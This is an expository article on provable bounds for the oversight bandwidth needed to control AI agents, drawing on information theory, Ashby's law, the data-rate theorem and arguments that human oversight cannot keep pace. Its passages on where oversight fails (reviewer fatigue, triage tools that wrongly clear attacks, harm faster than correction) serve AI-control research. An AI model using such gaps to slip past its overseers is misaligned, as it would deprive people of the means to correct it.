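# Provable bounds on the oversight needed to control AI systems as their capability grows

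## What oversight bandwidth means and what a bound would say

Oversight bandwidth is the amount of supervision, in some stated unit, that an overseer gives an AI system. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another system that they trust. People read, judge and type slowly, while AI systems act faster and in more ways as they become more capable. AI safety researchers therefore want to know how much supervision is enough to keep such a system under control, and how much is certainly too little. Two branches of mathematics have roughly similar theorems. Control theory studies how to hold a machine or process near a desired state by measuring and correcting it, and learning theory studies how many examples or answers a learner needs before it performs well. Neither seems to have a theorem that covers AI systems of arbitrary capability, but both have partial results, in different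 units and under different assumptions.

A programmer who tries to read everything a coding agent writes will already struggle to keep up. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code and found that each user instruction leads to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 238 words a minute, the silent reading speed for English non-fiction that Brysbaert (2019) estimated from 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?*, and code probably takes longer than prose. The agent often finishes much sooner. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts around 45 seconds. The word count is a mean and the turn length is a median from different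 data, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the same study of autonomy, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Whether supervision fell or rose with experience therefore depends on whether it is measured by approvals or interruptions.

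### The units of supervision

A theorem about how much supervision is enough needs a unit for measuring supervision. Suppose an agent performs 600 actions an hour, and a reviewer reads a 100-word summary of each of 60 actions and answers yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Unit | What it counts | This reviewer's supply |
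|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | Information sent to the system per unit of time | At most 1/60 of a bit per second |
| Total bits | All the information ever sent | At most 2,400 bits in a 40-hour week |
| Queries answered | Questions that the overseer settles | 60 an hour |
| Bits inspected per decision | Material the overseer looks at before one judgment | About 4,800, at 8 bits a character |
| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewed actions divided by all actions | 10% |

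If the agent doubles its speed, the share reviewed drops to 5% and the other four numbers don't change. If the reviewer says yes 99 times in 100, there are still 60 queries an hour, but the answers together carry only about 5 bits of information an hour.

Some conversions hold, but only in one direction. An answer picked from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a proof that a task needs 10 bits also proves that it needs at least 10 yes/no answers. However, a task that needs few bits can still need many queries if the form of the questions is restricted. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 settings is safe. An overseer who may send any message can name the safe setting in 10 bits, while one who may only answer questions of the form "is it this one?" might have to answer 1,023 of them.

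The share of actions reviewed is the easiest unit for companies to report, but it is an unreliable measure of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from READY, a way of measuring how much human oversight systems need, in which two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same 76% reliability target. Accuracy alone evidently does not determine the share that needs review. An action can also count as reviewed when the review yielded almost no information. The same work cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

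One person can also send information only up to a rough maximum rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and perception. This rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of the task a person removes each second, so it depends on which keys a typist presses, not how hard. The reviewer in the table sends information at most 1/600 as fast, which suggests that the design of the review limits the reviewer more than the human nervous system does.

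### The form of the theorem

Let c stand for a level of capability and S(c) for the set of AI systems at that level. Fix what counts as failure, say an unauthorised payment, and a tolerated probability of failure δ, say 1%. A complete theorem would have two halves:

- Upper bound: some method of oversight that uses at most B⁺(c) keeps the probability of failure at or below δ for every system in S(c).
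- Lower bound: for every method that uses less than B⁻(c), some system in S(c) fails with probability above δ.

When the two amounts are equal, they give B(c), the oversight that level c requires. An upper bound can be proved by showing one method that works. A lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must rule out methods nobody has thought of yet. A lower bound also concerns the worst system in the set, so a particular system of the same capability may need less oversight.

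What a bound would say depends heavily on what c measures, and there is no agreed scale. In the data-rate theorem, a result about stabilising systems whose errors grow by themselves, the closest equivalent to c is how fast the errors grow. In work on agents that ask a mentor for help, it may be the variety of situations that the mentor's rules have to cover. In work on debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, it may be the length of the computation under dispute.

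How B(c) grows with capability matters most in the long run. Suppose a system grows from 1,000 actions a day to 1,000,000. If B(c) is constant, the 20 answers a day that sufficed before still suffice. If B(c) grows slowly, for instance as the logarithm of the number of actions, the requirement doubles from about 10 answers to about 20. If B(c) is proportional to the number of actions, an overseer who had to check 10 actions a day must now check 10,000. B(c) may also be unbounded, meaning that beyond some level of capability no finite amount of oversight suffices. This would happen if a system could do irreparable damage before any correction could arrive, because messages sent after the damage could not undo it.

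Today, the reviewer time needed mostly grows in proportion to the number of outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time for each and C is the reviewer time available. A team with 80 hours a week that spends ten minutes on each output can review 480. Training, tools and hiring raise C, but more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. If a fraction p of outputs contain errors and reviewers catch a fraction d of those errors, they miss Vp(1 − d). With p at 2% and d at 90%, they miss about one error in 480 outputs and about ten in 4,800. These figures assume that d stays constant, but reviewers become more lenient and less reliable when they have less time for each item.

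*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and notes that it can set in long before any visible failure, as repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. These examples show what happens when a method of oversight needs human review in proportion to activity, but the available review does not grow in proportion. They do not prove that B(c) has to be proportional to activity.

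### Control, oversight and "low-bandwidth oversight"

In engineering, controlling a system means keeping stated variables within stated limits, such as a room's temperature between 18 and 22 degrees or an agent's spending below $500 a day. "Oversight" is a looser term. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two by timing and level. They define control as operational, acting before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision", and "oversight bandwidth" uses "oversight" in this broad sense.

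Oversight and control are connected, since oversight that aims to prevent harm has to trigger some control. An anomaly detector that alerts a human can prevent harm only if the human can then stop the system. A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer the next day has exercised oversight without control, which may be enough for that kind of harm. It is not enough when harm occurs faster than a person can understand and react, a failure that Manheim and Homewood describe as a speed mismatch.

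So the same bits can be very useful or useless, depending on when they arrive. Suppose the programmer finishes reading ten minutes after the agent has deleted a database. If a backup exists, the reading can still lead to a repair; if not, it does not count toward a bound on control. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample looked irreversible, which would mean that most could be reviewed afterwards. But the company's own model made that classification, judging one call at a time, and a single bad call can do serious damage.

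Manheim and Homewood also draw on control theory to warn more generally that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. They think adequate controls become impossible to design when the context changes or nobody has constrained the scope of a system's actions, at least until someone builds reliable models of the world that can be used to prove claims. Theorems about control bandwidth mostly start from a known system, which is a strong assumption for AI.

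Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI in which a human answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to many assistants. In work on this proposal, "low-bandwidth oversight" means that each human sees only a small piece of the task. Paul Christiano proposed this restriction in *Universality and security amplification* because he worried about "attacks", messages such as clever arguments that make a person stop cooperating. If each person sees only simple questions, there are few enough possible questions to search for attacks in advance. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contained no attack, unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. Identifying one query in sets of those sizes takes about 27 and 100 bits respectively.

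In this proposal, bandwidth is the amount of information one human sees at a time, which is close to the table's bits inspected per decision. It is kept low deliberately as a protection, unlike the programmer's slow reading, which is a shortage of capacity. The group as a whole may still answer an enormous number of questions. However, the protection makes the group less capable. For example, a group in which nobody reads a whole French sentence will translate French worse than one competent translator.

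### Measuring information

Lower bounds on oversight usually come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty of a variable X in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. If an agent's plan contains one of four equally likely faults, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes/no questions will find the fault. Lopsided probabilities give less. When a reviewer approves 99% of requests, each answer has an entropy of 0.01 × log₂ 100 + 0.99 × log₂(100/99), or about 0.08 bits, and sixty of them come to the 5 bits an hour mentioned above.

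Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose there are four equally likely faults, so the uncertainty is 2 bits, and a log shows whether the fault is one of the first two or one of the last two. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the log carries 1 bit about the fault.

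A channel is anything that turns a sent message into a received one, perhaps with errors, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. If a reviewer's yes/no verdicts are wrong at random 11% of the time, the capacity is 1 minus the entropy of an 11% chance, or about half a bit per verdict. Shannon's coding theorem shows that at rates below capacity, long messages with enough redundancy can get through with an error probability as small as one likes, and that no scheme can achieve this at rates above capacity. However, long messages take time to send, and the supervised system may keep changing in the meantime.

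By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. A summary of the log above can therefore carry at most 1 bit about the fault, however capable the AI system that writes it. The summary may still save a slow reader time, giving them in a form they can use in one minute what would otherwise have taken an hour. This limit may not hold if the summariser has its own access to the plan, because Z then depends on X through more than the log.

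Fano's inequality turns missing information into unavoidable error. Let X take one of M equally likely values and let someone guess it from Y. In its simplest form the inequality states that

P(error) ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ M.

In the earlier example, one of 1,024 settings is safe, so H(X) is 10 bits. If the mutual information between the overseer's messages and the safe setting is 4 bits, then 6 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, any method of guessing errs with probability at least (6 − 1)/10, or one half. The true error can be much higher. If the overseer has only 16 possible messages, for example, the guess is right at most 16 times in 1,024. But a channel that delivers the complete answer four times in ten and nothing otherwise also carries 4 bits on average, with an error of about 60%. The inequality has to hold for both channels, which is why it looks weak in the first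 case and why it can support a claim about every possible method.

### Measuring learning

Learning theory more often counts mistakes or examples. It also measures regret, which is how far a learner's total score falls short of what a stated comparison policy would have earned. If a mentor's policy would earn 1 point every round, and the learner earns nothing for ten rounds and 1 point a round from then on, the regret is 10 after 100 rounds and still 10 after 10,000. Many theorems allow regret to grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A falling average is reassuring only when the learner can recover from each mistake, and an agent that permanently destroys its employer's records in round 3 cannot.

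The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich its class of possible rules is. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "block the action if its risk score exceeds t" have dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds t. Any single action is blocked by some thresholds and allowed by others, but no threshold blocks an action with score 3 and allows one with score 7. Rules that block every score between a and b have dimension 2. They can label any two different scores in all four ways, but they can't block the highest and lowest of three scores while allowing the middle one.

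If some rule in the class is correct, the number of labelled examples that suffices to learn it grows roughly as the class's VC dimension divided by the tolerated error rate. For a class of dimension 10 and a tolerance of 1%, that is on the order of a thousand labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The class of all possible rules over infinitely many cases has infinite dimension, so no fixed number of an overseer's labels is enough to learn every rule in it.

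## Ashby's law of requisite variety and the information limit on control

Information helps only an overseer who can act on it. An overseer who knows which of 1,024 settings is safe will still fail if the only available button switches between two other settings. The best-known limit on what a set of responses can achieve comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of distinct forms something can take, or the logarithm of that number.

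Ashby described control as a game in which a disturbance D occurs, a regulator sees it and picks a response R, and a fixed table gives the outcome E for each pair of D and R. Suppose a dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and starts at 0. A faulty agent moves it forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. An overseer sees the movement and can either leave the dial alone or push it one place further, with position 3 wrapping around to 0.

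| Agent moves the dial by | Position if the overseer leaves it | Position if the overseer pushes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The overseer can restore position 0 after a movement of 0 or 3, but not after a movement of 1 or 2. No strategy makes the dial end in the same position every time. Each position appears only once in each column, so when a strategy picks one cell from each of the four rows, any one position can fill at most two of those cells. The four cells must therefore contain at least two different positions. By the same count, a regulator with c responses to r disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c. An overseer with four responses, pushing by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, could restore position 0 every time.

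The entropy form covers disturbances that are not equally likely. It needs a condition that matches "each position appears only once in each column": when the response is fixed, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). In other words, a fixed response must not merge different disturbances into one outcome. The proof starts with two ways of writing the joint entropy of D and R:

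H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

By the condition, H(D|R) is at most H(E|R), which in turn is at most H(E). Substituting and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)] ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If the four movements of the dial are equally likely, H(D) is 2 bits. Two responses supply at most 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the final position remains.

The quantity in square brackets is the mutual information between disturbance and response, so the middle expression is stricter than the usual statement of the law. An overseer who pushes the dial at random has one bit of variety in their responses, but the mutual information is zero, so they remove no uncertainty. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

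Ashby also dealt with tables that break the condition. If some disturbances have the same effect as each other, whatever the regulator does, the bound falls to H(D) − K − H(R), where K measures the variety removed without any response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of the principle, calls this "buffering". For example, an agent without network access might write any of 1,024 equally likely emails. Because none can leave the machine, the missing connection removes 10 bits of variety from what reaches the outside world, and nobody has to read the emails.

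Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table, so no new device can overturn it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticized the law for this, calling it "a limited tautology" and warning that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The two positions are compatible because the counting is beyond dispute, but we need evidence that a real situation fits the table, and in particular that no single response deals with many disturbances at once.

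### What one bit of observation can achieve

Ashby's law starts from a disturbance that the regulator can see. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much the seeing itself contributes. They compared open-loop control, in which a controller acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, in which it observes first. Let X be the system's state and C the action that the controller takes. Their bound is

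ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that control with observation removes, and ΔH_open is the most that control without observation can remove.

A short derivation shows where the two terms come from. Write X′ for the state after the action. Since knowing C cannot raise the average uncertainty about X′,

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X′|C) = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)].

The mutual information is the information the controller gains by observing the system. The term in square brackets is the entropy that the chosen action then removes from the distribution of states still possible. No action can remove more than ΔH_open, provided that ΔH_open is defined, as in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), as the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution of states.

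In the simplest case, a controller can only flip a switch or leave it as it is. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have set the switch correctly or wrongly. Flipping it without looking leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so ΔH_open is zero. A reviewer who misjudges the setting 11% of the time, like the one whose verdicts carried half a bit each, flips the switch whenever it looks wrong. The switch is then wrong 11% of the time, so the uncertainty falls to about half a bit. This reduction equals the information the reviewer obtained, which is the most the bound allows.

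When the controller has powerful actions, one bit of observation can provide far more than one bit of control. People often summarise the result as a limit of one bit of control per bit of observation, which holds for the switch but not in general. Suppose an agent has left a server in one of 2,048 equally likely broken states, half caused by software faults and half by configuration faults. One script repairs any software fault and another repairs any configuration fault, but there is time to run only one, and the wrong script changes nothing.

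An operator who runs a script without knowing the type of fault repairs the server half the time. Otherwise 1,024 states remain possible, so the remaining entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, down from 11. If a log shows which type of fault occurred, the operator always repairs the server and no entropy remains. This one bit of observation removes 6 more bits of entropy than acting blindly does. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open is about 10 bits, the amount that the software script would remove if every fault were a software fault. Setting ΔH_open to the 5 bits that blind action removes in this case would give the wrong bound.

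John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. The answer depends on how one measures optimization. A common measure counts a result as k bits if random behaviour would do as well only once in 2ᵏ tries. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two known 100-bit codes opens a vault, so that opening it counts as 100 bits. Someone who can't see the coin picks the right code half the time and averages 50 bits, while someone who sees it always scores 100. The one bit of observation adds 50 bits of optimization, and it would add more if the code were longer.

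The probability of success, however, has only doubled, and one bit can never more than double it. Suppose an overseer receives a message with m possible values and then acts. A blind overseer, who doesn't receive the message, could pick one of the m values at random and act as if it had arrived. The guess would be right with probability 1/m, so the blind overseer would succeed at least 1/m as often as the informed one. So if the best blind policy succeeds with probability p, certain success requires at least log₂(1/p) bits. That is 10 bits if blind action works once in 1,024 times and 1 bit if it works half the time. The overseer needs no information if some action, such as shutting the system down, is always acceptable.

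The Touchette–Lloyd bound is of limited use for oversight because it covers a single action and its extension to many steps is much weaker. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) explains that simply summing the information gathered at each step leaves out the link between earlier measurements and the current action, and some strategies can violate the resulting inequality. Continuing control therefore needs a different theory, based on rates per unit time.

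The bound also concerns uncertainty, not safety. Entropy is zero if an agent predictably deletes the database every day, and high if it produces a thousand different harmless reports. Touchette and Lloyd called the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control and said that control requires more. Limiting entropy is a prerequisite only where few outcomes are acceptable. If half of all outcomes are acceptable, a system can stay safe while keeping nearly all of its entropy.

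### Whether an overseer needs a model

If an overseer must match responses to disturbances, it seems they must also understand the system that produces them. People usually support this claim by citing the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Conant and Ashby considered a system with states S and a regulator with responses R, which together determine an outcome Z. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator assigns one response to each state of the system.

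The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the outcomes less evenly spread and so lowers their entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them leaves the entropy unchanged and gives a rule that assigns a single response to each state.

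Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean only a rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. An overseer who revokes an agent's access no matter what it is doing follows such a rule, with the same response for every state. If the outcome is then always the same, this overseer is optimal and counts as a model of the agent despite knowing nothing about it. The theorem therefore does not show that a regulator must be able to predict the system or represent how it works.

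The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond differently to every state, so it does not cover a reviewer who sees only a partial log. It further assumes that the probabilities of the states stay constant or change slowly. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though these are more complex than they need to be. They also noted that one could judge success by whether outcomes fall within a set of good ones, which is closer to what an overseer of an AI system wants than low entropy is.

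Their discussion of timing is arguably more useful for oversight than the theorem. A regulator that responds only to errors cannot remove all variation, because it can act only after an error occurs. A regulator that observes the cause can in principle prevent the error. Their example is a cow, whose nervous system senses cold air on the skin and triggers heat production before the blood cools. Similarly, a reviewer who reads an agent's payment plan can stop a bad payment before it is made, while one who reads only the bank statement can respond only afterwards.

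The internal model principle in control theory supports a stronger claim about models, though under stricter conditions. A controller that receives only the error, meaning the difference between the actual and desired state, can regulate perfectly only if it contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. Suppose a steady draught cools a room, and the heater's controller receives only the temperature error. When the error is zero, the controller has no sign of the draught, yet the heater must keep running at the power that offsets it, so the controller must store that power level. If the draught rises and falls in a regular cycle, the controller must generate the same cycle.

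Abstract versions of the principle replace the room with any deterministic system that changes state in discrete steps. If the controller's next state depends only on its present one, and the controller still stays synchronized with what it observes of the system, then it simulates at least part of the system. If its observations over time are also enough to tell all starting states apart, the simulation is faithful in every detail. Without that condition, the simulation may be very crude. For example, if a robot walks along a line one square at a time, a controller that alternates between "odd" and "even" stays synchronized forever without representing which square the robot is on.

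An overseer needs to model only the disturbances they must cancel, not everything the AI system does. A thermostat can keep a room within a degree of its target without a model of the draughts, and a person limiting an agent's spending doesn't need to know about its writing style. Ashby defended such partial models. Someone who knows only the rules for multiplying odd and even numbers, such as that an even number times an odd number is even, knows very little about multiplication but can always tell whether a product is odd or even. He thought that an observer of a very large system has to accept this kind of partial knowledge. The difficulty with AI is finding a simplification that still predicts the dangerous actions.

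### The argument that human oversight must fail

The law of requisite variety seems to offer a quick proof that people cannot control advanced AI. An AI system can behave in more ways than people can respond to, and only variety can absorb variety, so some behaviour must escape control. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defends this conclusion with arguments from several fields, claiming that advanced AI can't be fully controlled and that the best people can hope for is "safer AI".

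Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He also holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Ashby's law is relevant to this standard because it rules out complete regulation whenever the variety of responses falls short by even a fraction of a bit. A small shortfall may mean a small chance of harm or a large one, depending on which outcomes remain possible.

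Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law directly to companies that run fleets of AI agents. They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They write the condition for adequate oversight as

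H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). The inequality holds for every oversight system, including one that ignores the agents completely, so it cannot show that any of them fails.

Combinatorial growth is also less alarming when measured in bits. If each of 100 agents independently chooses one of 20 actions, there are 20¹⁰⁰ combinations, but specifying one takes only about 432 bits. Doubling the number of agents squares the number of combinations but only doubles the bits. An overseer whose messages have a fixed length would still fall behind eventually, but the shortfall would grow only linearly with the number of agents.

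Telukunta and colleagues leave room for effective oversight with a second condition, V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where G is the gain from tools such as automated triage, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to people. They want companies to check the condition when variety peaks and to block deployment if it isn't met. They note that automated deployment keeps adding agents, so a fixed G will eventually be too small. A deployment can fail this condition, which makes it more useful than the entropy inequality, but it still compares human variety with all of the agents' variety.

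Under Ashby's law, the variety an overseer needs depends on the disturbances that would affect the outcomes people care about if nobody responded, so it need not match the full variety of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can rephrase a report in a million ways and make an unauthorised payment in a thousand. If only payments matter, the overseer needs no responses to the million phrasings. If freezing an account blocks all thousand payments, that one response is enough. The overseer needs only the smallest set of responses that includes a suitable one for each threatening disturbance, and that set can contain far fewer responses than there are disturbances.

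An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows why this distinction matters. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what he would need for complete regulation. This shortfall would rule out complete regulation only if every manoeuvre posed a different threat. Generals can still win battles, presumably because most manoeuvres do not need a separate reply.

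The overseer also need not supply every response personally. Ashby applied his law to Hitler and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", though he left it to the future to test this claim. But a dictator has officials and police who respond to most disturbances without consulting him. In Ashby's own account of control, a controller chooses the target and a separate regulator responds to every disturbance on the way to it. In the dial example, a person could specify one of four positions, which takes 2 bits, and a machine with all four responses could hold the dial there through a million disturbances.

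Delegating regulation to an AI system reduces the work left for people, but the system's own faults become disturbances that someone has to handle. A triage tool that sends 1% of cases to a reviewer decides the other 99% by itself. If it wrongly clears an attack, the reviewer never sees the case, so greater variety on the reviewer's side does not help. Control then depends on how far people can trust their tools, which Ashby's law does not determine.

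Suppose that this trust is justified. An AI system reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem and asks a team of people whenever it is unsure. Even then the demand on the team could develop in four ways:

- The decisions that need human input multiply faster than people can make them, and people lose control even though the system cooperates fully.
- The decisions multiply, but people increase their own mental capacity, for instance through technology that enhances cognition, and keep up.
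- The system grows more complex, but the number of important decisions per hour stays about the same.
- People need to convey only a finite amount of information about what they want, and once they have done so the system needs no further monitoring.

The law is consistent with all four, since it takes the variety of the disturbances as given and does not predict how that variety will grow. The third would take great luck to come about by accident, but designers can work towards it by restricting what agents can reach, as with the emails that never left the machine. However, each restriction also removes useful actions.

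The fourth possibility depends on how long the message is. A short message might be enough if the system's concepts resemble human ones. Otherwise, the message might have to be about as long as a complete specification of a human brain, and the system might have to consult simulated people before its major decisions. Even a complete message could go out of date if people's wishes or circumstances changed, and the team would then have to start answering questions again.

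## The minimum data rate for controlling an unstable system

A controller needs a continuing supply of new information to control a system that keeps drifting away from its target. For systems that follow known linear equations, a result in control theory called the data-rate theorem gives the exact amount of information per unit of time that is enough. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, credit the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and more general ones to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others.

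### One unstable variable

Let x(t) be the deviation of some quantity from its target at step t, and u(t) the correction that a controller applies. Suppose that

x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t),

where λ is greater than 1, so that a deviation left alone grows by the factor λ at every step. A sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only R bits per step, which arrive without error. At the start the controller knows only that x lies in some interval of length L.

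Each step multiplies the length of this interval by λ. The correction moves the interval but cannot shorten it, because the controller must apply the same correction whichever point in the interval is the true one. Only the sensor's message can shorten it. An R-bit message can take 2ᴿ values, so at best it splits the interval into 2ᴿ equal parts. Together, these effects multiply the length by at least λ/2ᴿ at each step, so the interval can shrink only if R exceeds log₂ λ.

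A lower bound must also cover other schemes, such as splitting the interval unevenly or making one message depend on earlier ones. Over t steps the controller receives one of at most 2ᴿᵗ sequences of messages. Grouping the starting points by the sequence they produce gives at least one group with a total length of L/2ᴿᵗ or more. Every starting point in that group leads to the same corrections, which shift the group without shrinking it, so after t steps its total length is at least L(λ/2ᴿ)ᵗ. If R is below log₂ λ, this length grows without limit and no fixed range can contain it. With λ = 2 and half a bit per step, for example, the uncertainty after 20 steps is at least 1,024 times the initial uncertainty.

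*Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) illustrates the same result with binary digits. When λ is 2, each step moves every digit of the deviation, written in binary, one place to the left, so a digit that was too small to matter crosses the binary point. To stop the deviation from growing, the controller must cancel one digit per step, which requires one bit of information to tell whether that digit is 0 or 1. When λ is 4, two digits cross the point at each step, so the controller needs two bits.

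The upper bound comes from a method that works, even when the system is also disturbed. Add a disturbance w(t) to the right-hand side of the equation, which can take any value between −Ω/2 and Ω/2. Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of length Δ centred on zero. The sensor splits the interval into 2ᴿ equal parts and names the one that contains x. The controller then applies the correction that brings the middle of that part to zero at the next step. The new interval has length λΔ/2ᴿ + Ω, which is no longer than the old one if

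Δ = Ω / (1 − λ/2ᴿ).

This length is finite and positive whenever R exceeds log₂ λ, so the upper and lower bounds match. When R equals log₂ λ, the splitting cancels the stretching, but each step still adds Ω of uncertainty, so the total keeps growing.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example with λ = 3/2 and disturbances of up to ½ in either direction. Since log₂ 1.5 is about 0.585, one bit per step is enough. The sensor reports only whether x is positive, and the controller subtracts 3/2 if it is and adds 3/2 if it isn't. If x starts between 0 and 2, growth takes it to between 0 and 3, the correction shifts it to between −1.5 and 1.5, and the disturbance leaves it between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative x, so x never leaves this range, even though the controller never receives its size.

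A better range costs more bits. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, a short text on control over digital channels, give a lower bound on the deviation that remains above the minimum rate. For the present example it yields these figures:

| Bits per step | Range that the worst deviations must reach |
|---|---|
| 0.585 or less | Unlimited |
| 0.6 | ±48 |
| 1 | ±2 |
| 2 | ±0.8 |
| 3 | ±0.62 |
| Unlimited | ±0.5 |

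The one-bit controller achieves the ±2 in the table, so no other one-bit scheme can do better in the worst case. Sending more than two or three bits per step helps little, because no message can contain information about a disturbance that has not happened yet. Near the minimum rate, the system is stable only in the sense that its deviation is finite. Keeping x within ±1 takes more than one bit per step, even though 0.6 bits would prevent it from growing forever.

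A rate such as 0.6 bits per step is an average. In five steps a deviation grows by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and three bits distinguish eight intervals, so a three-bit message every five steps is enough. However, this scheme leaves an uncertainty of ±130 at each measurement.

The lower bound depends on what is known about the disturbances. Sahai and Mitter point out that if λ is 4 but the disturbance is always either +1 or −1, one bit per step is enough, rather than the two given by the formula, because one bit can report which disturbance occurred. If disturbances have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, the minimum rate stays the same, but a deviation will eventually fall outside all of a sensor's intervals if they are fixed. Gupta and Murray note that the sensor needs intervals that widen and narrow as the deviation does.

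### Several variables and continuous time

Most systems have many variables that affect one another. In a linear system, it is usually possible to describe the state by combinations of variables, called modes, that evolve independently. Each mode has its own multiplier λᵢ, an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the system. If the sensor can observe the unstable modes and the controller can influence them, the condition for stability becomes

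R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum includes only modes whose multipliers are at least 1 in size. The counting argument is the same as before, with volume in place of length. Each step multiplies the volume of uncertainty in the unstable directions by the product of their multipliers, and the messages have to divide it by more.

Take a system with three modes and disturbances of up to ½ on each.

| Multiplier | Bits needed per step | What happens without feedback |
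|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.585 | Deviation triples every step |
| 1.5 | 0.585 | Deviation grows by half every step |
| 0.8 | 0 | Deviation stays within ±2.5 |

The total is about 2.17 bits per step. A simple scheme with 3 bits per step splits the range of uncertainty about the first mode into four parts and about the second into two, which keeps each within ±2. The third mode needs no messages because its deviation shrinks by a fifth at each step, so disturbances of up to ½ can never push it beyond 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

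The formula must leave out the stable third mode, because shrinking uncertainty about that mode does not limit deviations in the first. If it were included, the volume of uncertainty would grow by a factor of only 3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.6 per step, giving a minimum of 1.85 bits. That is too few, because a region's volume can stay constant while the region becomes ever longer and thinner.
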